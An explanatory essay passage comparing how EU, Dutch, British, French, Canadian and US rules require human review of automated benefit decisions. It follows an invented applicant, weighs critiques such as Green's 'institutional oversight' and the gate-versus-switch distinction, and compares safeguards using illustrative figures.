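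The directive is narrower in other respects. It does not cover software that only applies a clear legal criterion, such as a minimum age, whereas the GDPR's ban can cover fixed rules. It binds about 97 federal institutions but not the Canada Revenue Agency. It is an instruction to departments rather than a law that gives individuals new rights. Departments must tell people how they can challenge a decision, but the directive does not itself provide the means to do so.

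If a department regards the refusal of a benefit as reversible because the applicant can appeal, it may arrive at Level II, where no person is necessary. If it considers that someone may lose their home before the appeal is decided, Level III seems more appropriate. Publishing the assessment at least lets outsiders object to the department's answers.

The 2023 text also said little about what the person who takes the final decision must do. In November 2024, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that at Levels III and IV people review the system's recommendations "for accuracy and appropriateness" and be able to override them. It also proposed telling people who are refused a benefit how officers used the system's output, which is what Jansen would want to know about Smit. The government amended the directive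 on 24 June 2025. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* lists transparency, senior-level accountability and testing among the main improvements, but it does not show whether the proposed wording on human review became binding.

The United States government uses a similar idea without levels. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued to federal agencies in April 2025, sets minimum practices for "high-impact AI". A system is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on someone's rights or safety, whether or not a person oversees that decision. The phrase "principal basis" is reminiscent of the SCHUFA judgment on credit scores.

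Agencies must test such a system, assess its impact, monitor it, train the people who operate it, and arrange suitable human oversight. They must also give affected people access to timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. The memorandum does not require a person to take every final decision, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive a required practice for a particular use. Agencies had a year to comply or stop using the system.

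The memorandum replaced one from March 2024, which had also asked agencies to let people opt out of some AI decisions where practicable. The White House can replace the 2025 text without asking Congress, so anyone relying on it should first check that it is still current.

### Jansen's application under each law

The Canadian and American rules bind only federal bodies, so they would not apply to a municipality. For the comparison, suppose that they did and that the model uses no sensitive data.

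| Law | Could the model refuse Jansen by itself? | What does the reviewer need? | When does a person act? | What can Jansen obtain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, under the GDPR and UAVG | No, because the refusal rests on profiling | Knowledge, time, information and authority to change the outcome | Before serious consequences | Reasons and an objection procedure |
| EU AI Act, once its postponed rules apply | The GDPR decides this | Competence, training, authority and support | While the system is in use | Notice, and an explanation of the model's role |
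| United Kingdom | Generally yes | No list in the statute, but involvement before a decision must be "meaningful" to avoid the safeguards | After the refusal, on request | Information, a chance to respond, human intervention and a way to contest |
| France | Only if the municipality can explain the result in detail | Enough independence from the software to decide an appeal | On appeal | An explanation and an appeal that software does not decide alone |
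| Canada, 2023 text | At Levels I and II | Authority to take the final decision at Levels III and IV | Before the decision at Levels III and IV | An explanation at the higher levels, and information on how to challenge the decision |
| United States, M-25-21 | The memorandum does not forbid it | Training and oversight suited to the use | At a point the agency chooses | Human review and an appeal, where appropriate |

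The difference in timing probably matters most for Jansen. In Britain and France, the model's refusal could take effect before anyone had read her letter about the temporary contracts. The Dutch rule requires Smit to intervene after the model produces its score and before any refusal.

The laws also differ if Smit is present but does very little. Suppose he sees only Jansen's name, the score and two buttons, and refuses her within ten seconds. Dutch and British law would probably still treat the decision as solely automated. The refusal would then be unlawful in the Netherlands, while in Britain Jansen would get the same safeguards as if Smit had not been involved. In Canada, the municipality could say that a human took the final decision, as the 2023 text requires at Level III, but it would also have to show that Smit had received the required training. In the United States, the score would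 be the principal basis for the refusal, so the minimum practices would apply even though Smit signed it.

Under Article 26 of the AI Act, Jansen's lawyer could ask what training and support Smit had received. The municipality would have trouble answering. However, it may not have to answer until August 2030 if its model was in use before December 2027 and has not changed significantly.

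## Is a human in the loop the right safeguard?

A human in the loop is a poor safeguard on its own, because someone who reviews files one at a time can't repair a bad model or decide whether the municipality should be using it. Critics object to the requirement for opposite reasons. Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, is puzzled that lawmakers want a person in the loop despite significant evidence that automation works well in high-stakes fields, including public administration. Green fears that the requirement lets governments use software they should have rejected.

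### Green's case against oversight policies

Of the 41 policies that Green collected, 20 restrict decisions that software makes alone, 14 emphasize that officials keep their discretion, and 7 call for "meaningful" human input. None of those 7 defines "meaningful" precisely.

Green bases his argument on the experiments in which people accept wrong outputs and override correct ones. He doubts that training can fully solve this, because checking a prediction can be harder than making one. Agencies usually buy a model because it predicts better than their staff, but they then rely on those staff to find its mistakes.

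Green concludes that oversight policies can do harm as well as fail to help. An agency that would otherwise hesitate to rely on a doubtful model feels safe doing so once an official can overrule the model. Like the EDPS, he thinks an agency should improve or drop a model that needs frequent overrides.

Green's main legal example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether a defendant will be arrested again. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult the tool when sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion and received a list of concerns about it. It then upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this is contradictory, because consulting the score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences.

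Requiring a human in the loop also affects who gets blamed. Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the companies behind the software also blamed its users. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. This is an example of a "moral crumple zone", where the people using a system take the blame for its failures. Green would mostly criticize the people who chose the system.

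Better reviewers would not fully answer him, because some systems are unjust even when they are accurate. Suppose the municipality sends inspectors to the home of everyone who has moved twice. Mr Smit may prevent every wrongful refusal that follows, but the inspectors will still have entered Ms Jansen's home, and his good work would make the policy easier to defend.

The claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is too general. Green himself mentions the child abuse hotline in Allegheny County, where staff overrode many wrong scores. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that agencies cannot assume review works until they have tested it. His argument that oversight makes bad systems look respectable rests on examples, and nobody knows how many agencies would have dropped a model if they could not point to a reviewer.

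### Proof before use

Green calls his alternative "institutional oversight". An agency must justify the algorithm in a written report, and the public or an elected body must approve the report before the agency may use the algorithm. Under this approach, the invented municipality would first ask whether its use of the model crosses a red line, meaning that neither accuracy nor supervision could make it acceptable. Green's examples of such uses are facial recognition and predictive policing. Scoring benefit applications probably does not cross that line, though some opponents of profiling would disagree.

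The municipality would then consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the model is. To be trustworthy, a model must have passed rigorous tests of accuracy and fairness, and outsiders must be able to examine its code, training data and development. The more harm a mistake can do, the stricter the tests should be. Green combines the two considerations as follows:

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
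|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm helping where research shows a benefit | Only people |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm helping where research shows a benefit |

Deciding whether Jansen deserves an exception takes a lot of discretion, and a model trained on skewed investigations isn't trustworthy, so a person should decide without it. Comparing her savings with the legal limit takes very little discretion, so well-tested software could do nearly all of that work. Risk selection is harder to place in the table. Green accepts learned models for pure prediction problems, and guessing which files contain a mistake is close to one, but the municipality also has to weigh how a check affects the applicant.

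If the model passes this stage, the municipality must test it with the people who will use it. Green suggests starting with laypeople in a laboratory, which is quick and does no harm, and then repeating the experiment with officials such as Smit. The municipality may introduce the model only if the results suggest that officials decide better with it and can do the checking expected of them. It also needs a plan for monitoring the officials afterwards, for instance by comparing their overrides across racial groups.

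Finally, the municipality publishes its report and asks for approval. Green bases this step on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to describe the intended uses, effects and governance of any surveillance technology. The city council discusses the report in public before it votes. Amsterdam came fairly close to Green's procedure with its Smart Check, but the city went ahead despite opposition from the council representing people on benefits.

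This procedure would be expensive for a small municipality. Municipalities could share the laboratory tests, but Green notes that officials' responses depend on local arrangements, so a good result in Utrecht might not hold in a smaller office with a backlog. Elected councils may also approve systems that treat people harshly, particularly people who seldom vote, so democratic review can't replace the courts. The procedure's main advantage is that the municipality has to show in advance that human review works, whereas now Jansen may have to show afterwards that it failed.

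### When "human in the loop" is only a slogan

Wilson and colleagues object to the phrase "human in the loop" itself. They trace it to engineering diagrams in which a sensor sends information to a controller, the controller instructs a machine, and the machine's movement changes what the sensor picks up next. A human operator can be part of that loop. A benefits decision has no such loop, because data arrive from many sources, a letter goes out, and the result doesn't routinely return to those sources.

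The phrase "in the loop" makes it easy to confuse two senses. In everyday speech, it only means being informed. If the municipality copied Smit into an email about every refusal, he would be in the loop in that sense, but not in the sense that matters to Jansen.

When a system is said to have a "human in the loop", Wilson and colleagues suggest asking whether the person helps to train the system or takes part in its decisions. If the person takes part in decisions, they suggest asking what effect that person has and whether anyone has produced evidence of it. They regard a claim about a person with no evident effect as probable humanwashing.

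That verdict may be unfair to an office that has good reviewers but hasn't yet measured their work, since a lack of evidence doesn't prove that the office meant to mislead. The questions are still useful for judging claims such as the Dutch tax authority's statement that a person intervenes for most of its selection instruments.

### A gate or a switch

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) replaces the idea of a human in the loop with a causal test of whether there would be a decision without that person. A person's role is constitutive if the process cannot produce a decision without them, and corrective if the process runs by itself but they can stop or change it. The paper compares the first role to a gate and the second to a switch.

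If the software prepares Jansen's refusal and waits for Smit's approval, Smit acts as a gate. If it sends the refusal at five o'clock unless Smit objects, he acts as a switch. When Smit is ill, all refusals go out unreviewed unless the software has to wait for his approval.

Smit's approval is a gate because the software cannot proceed without it, but it does not necessarily protect anyone, since he can click without reading. Baum and Laux hold that real oversight requires a person who is systematically prepared, consciously monitors the process, and can intervene to reduce the risks substantially. They argue that such a supervisor may protect people better than someone who must approve every decision but does so without thinking. They therefore think that Article 14 of the AI Act, properly applied, may protect people better than the mere human presence that the wording of Article 22 of the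 GDPR seems to require.

The comparison is uneven because it sets a good supervisor against a bad reviewer. A good reviewer would phone Jansen and learn about her temporary contracts. A supervisor at a dashboard would probably leave her file alone, since nothing about it looks unusual. But the supervisor sees many cases and might notice that most of the last fifty refusals went to people who had moved house.

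Whether a review helps Jansen also depends on when it happens. A supervisor who reviews the week's refusals on Friday can correct hers if the letters go out on Monday. If they went out on Wednesday, the review can improve later decisions, but it helps Jansen only if the municipality reopens her case. A supervisor can also set limits in advance, for example by blocking the software from refusing anyone because of house moves.

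The same person may have to approve individual decisions and decide when to stop the whole system. Baum and Laux warn that combining these roles compromises the distance oversight needs. After approving files all day, Smit is badly placed to notice that the whole process has gone wrong. Baum and Laux suggest that someone independent of his work examine the overall pattern of decisions, and that the system show where his judgments differ from independent benchmarks.

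The choice between the two roles should depend on which default does less harm. Software could grant clear applications unless a supervisor stops it, while a person would have to approve every refusal. But waiting for that person's decision would also leave Jansen without an income, so the municipality would need to set a deadline or pay applicants an advance while they wait.

### Give the reviewer a defined job

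Defenders of human involvement agree with much of this criticism but draw a different conclusion. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) take no position on whether people or algorithms should decide, but argue that lawmakers who want a person in the process should specify what that person is there to do.

"Humans in the Loop" describes the "MABA-MABA trap", named after engineers' lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A lawmaker falls into it by expecting that combining fast but inflexible software with flexible but slow people will produce a system that is fast and flexible. The system may just as easily be slow and inflexible. The combination can also fail in other ways, as it did on the destroyer USS John McCain, which collided with another vessel in 2017, killing ten sailors. The captain had distrusted a new navigation system and switched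 it to manual, without knowing that this removed safeguards and let crew members transfer the steering by accident. The screen showed who was steering, but in type so small that neither helmsman noticed. The Navy charged the captain with homicide.

Crootof and colleagues list nine purposes a person might serve:

- correcting errors, including biased results and results that don't suit the circumstances;
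- acting as a backup when the system fails;
- giving reasons for the decision;
- protecting the affected person's dignity;
- taking responsibility;
- standing in for other people and human values, or as proof that someone has done something;
- slowing the process down;
- keeping a human job in existence;
- helping people to use the system.

The list weakens part of Green's argument. His experimental evidence is mostly about correcting errors, and a reviewer who is mediocre at that may still listen to Jansen or explain a refusal to her. But these purposes partly depend on each other, because Smit's explanations and hearings are worth little if he can't recognise a wrong score and change the result.

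An American case supports both sides. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to accuse people of fraud. It sent them questionnaires, often through online mailboxes they did not check, and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds if they did not answer. Crootof and colleagues report that 93% of the accusations made without human involvement were wrong, compared with 44% of those a person had reviewed. After a class action, the state promised to involve a person in every finding of fraud.

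The reviewers probably helped a lot, but the figures don't measure exactly how much, because the reviewed cases may have differed from the others. Yet Michigan could have met a simple human review requirement and still falsely accused almost half of the people it charged. Green's procedure might have stopped the system before it accused anyone.

### Organisation around the reviewer

Lazcoz and de Hert sum up the defenders' position: "Human intervention will not work without human governance". They want the data protection impact assessment (DPIA) to provide that governance. The GDPR requires a DPIA for extensive automated evaluations that lead to decisions with serious effects, even if a person takes the final decision. Adding a reviewer therefore doesn't exempt an organisation from this duty, although it may exempt it from others.

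In their view, the organisation should record who intervenes, when, and with what authority, and should keep checking whether the intervention has any effect. It should assess many decisions together, because a single case cannot reveal automation bias. It should also examine officials' incentives, since they are unlikely to review a decision properly if doing so is more of a burden than the decision seems to justify.

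An organisation that finds its review meaningless should first try dividing the work differently, for example by leaving patterns across many cases to the algorithm and individual circumstances to the official. If nothing helps, Lazcoz and de Hert conclude that the decisions are solely automated and that the organisation must stop making them this way unless an exception in Article 22 applies. Their position is quite close to Green's, although he would require the evidence and public approval beforehand.

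Their proposal depends on organisations assessing themselves honestly. Under the GDPR, organisations must seek the views of affected people only "where appropriate", and the Dutch tax authority had no DPIA for most of its selection instruments. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* also calls for continuous and rigorous assessment, and warns that oversight without it could leave affected people worse off.

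### Designing for an argument

In *Human intervention in automated decision-making* (2019), Marco Almada argues that a right to human intervention can fail because people lack the information to use it, or because the person who intervenes brings new biases. He therefore wants developers to make it a requirement that people can contest decisions, and to apply it at every stage of a system's life, an approach he calls "contestability by design". *Designing for Contestation* (2021) quotes him as saying that, at a minimum, both users and third parties should be able to seek human intervention effectively.

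For Jansen's municipality, this could begin before it buys the model. Researchers writing in Pursuit, a University of Melbourne publication, note that Almada's approach stresses participation by the people a system is most likely to affect. Tenants on temporary contracts might have warned the developers about house moves. Later, the letter could list the facts that led to the flag and give Jansen an easy way to correct them. A legal aid office could challenge the use of house moves for all its clients at once, and the municipality would have to be able to find and reopen their cases.

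Sarra (2020), in *Put Dialectics into the Machine*, adds that the right to contest a decision is more than the right to human intervention or a general objection to the outcome. A second official may reread Jansen's file, which counts as human intervention, and refuse her again without answering her point about the contracts.

Good design can't get everyone to appeal. *Designing for Contestation* cites a survey by Sarah Myers West in which 245 social media users had chosen not to appeal against a platform's decision. Some didn't know how to appeal, and others expected no response. A clear form and quick replies would help with both problems, but perhaps wouldn't help someone who is too ill or frightened to open the decision letter.

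### Four safeguards for the same applications

The municipality can compare its options by working out who would still get the wrong decision under each. Suppose it gets 5,000 applications a year. The model flags 1,000 of them, including 300 from people who are entitled to the benefit. Of the 4,000 it doesn't flag, 200 come from people who are not entitled. An official can study ten files a day and recognises everyone who isn't entitled. These figures and those that follow are invented.

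Officials need 100 working days to review every flag before any refusal. With enough time and information, they might catch 240 of the 300 wrong flags, so 60 entitled people would still be refused. This safeguard is the best of the four at finding facts nobody foresaw, such as Jansen's contracts. But nobody reads the other 4,000 applications, and an official who sees one file at a time can easily miss unequal treatment between groups.

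If officials review refusals only on request, the software immediately refuses all 1,000 flagged applicants, which the Netherlands would have to authorise by a specific law. If 120 of the 300 entitled applicants ask for review and 96 succeed, 204 remain without the benefit. Another 70 who aren't entitled also ask, so officials spend 19 days on 190 files. Pursuit raises the concern that human review could become too much work for a team. The workload is manageable here only because most applicants don't ask. If all 1,000 did, review would take 100 days, the same time as reviewing every flag in advance, and the applicants would have lost their income in the meantime.

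In a statistical audit, the software again refuses everyone it flags, but officials study random samples of 200 flagged and 200 unflagged applications. This takes 40 days and should uncover about 60 wrongful refusals and 10 mistaken payments. The other 240 people wrongly refused get no help unless the municipality acts on the findings. The audit is much better at revealing patterns. If half of the sampled flags concern tenants on temporary contracts, officials may find that 40 of those 100 flags are wrong, compared with 20 of the other 100. The municipality would then have good reason to examine how the model treats house moves.

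The municipality could also do without the model and spend 100 days checking 1,000 applications chosen at random. About 180 of these would come from people who aren't entitled, compared with 700 among the model's flags, and another 720 people who aren't entitled would receive the benefit by mistake. If officials wrongly refused 5% of the 820 entitled applicants they checked, 41 people would go without the benefit. Only this option answers the objection that the municipality shouldn't profile applicants. It doesn't remove the officials' prejudices, and mistaken payments can hurt recipients if the municipality later demands the money back. Checking all 5,000 applications would avoid many of those payments but take 500 days.

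| Safeguard | Working days | Entitled people still refused | People paid by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of every flag | 100 | 60 | 200 |
| Review on request | 19 | 204 | 200 |
| Statistical audit, without further action | 40 | 240 | 190 |
| No model, random checks | 100 | 41 | 720 |

Different assumptions would change the totals, which are in days and don't measure how each option affects applicants. For example, a hurried review of every flag could leave more people wrongly refused than a well-publicised right to request a review. The municipality would need data from its own office before choosing.

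The municipality can also combine safeguards. Suppose the audit leads the developers to correct how the model treats house moves, which cuts the wrong flags from 300 to 150. Officials then have 850 flags to review, which takes 85 days. If they catch the same share of wrong flags as before, they miss 30 instead of 60. The audit and review together take 125 days, 25 more than review alone, and 30 fewer people wrongly go without social assistance. If the developers can't correct the fault, officials will face the same wrong flags next year, and the case for abandoning the model becomes much stronger.
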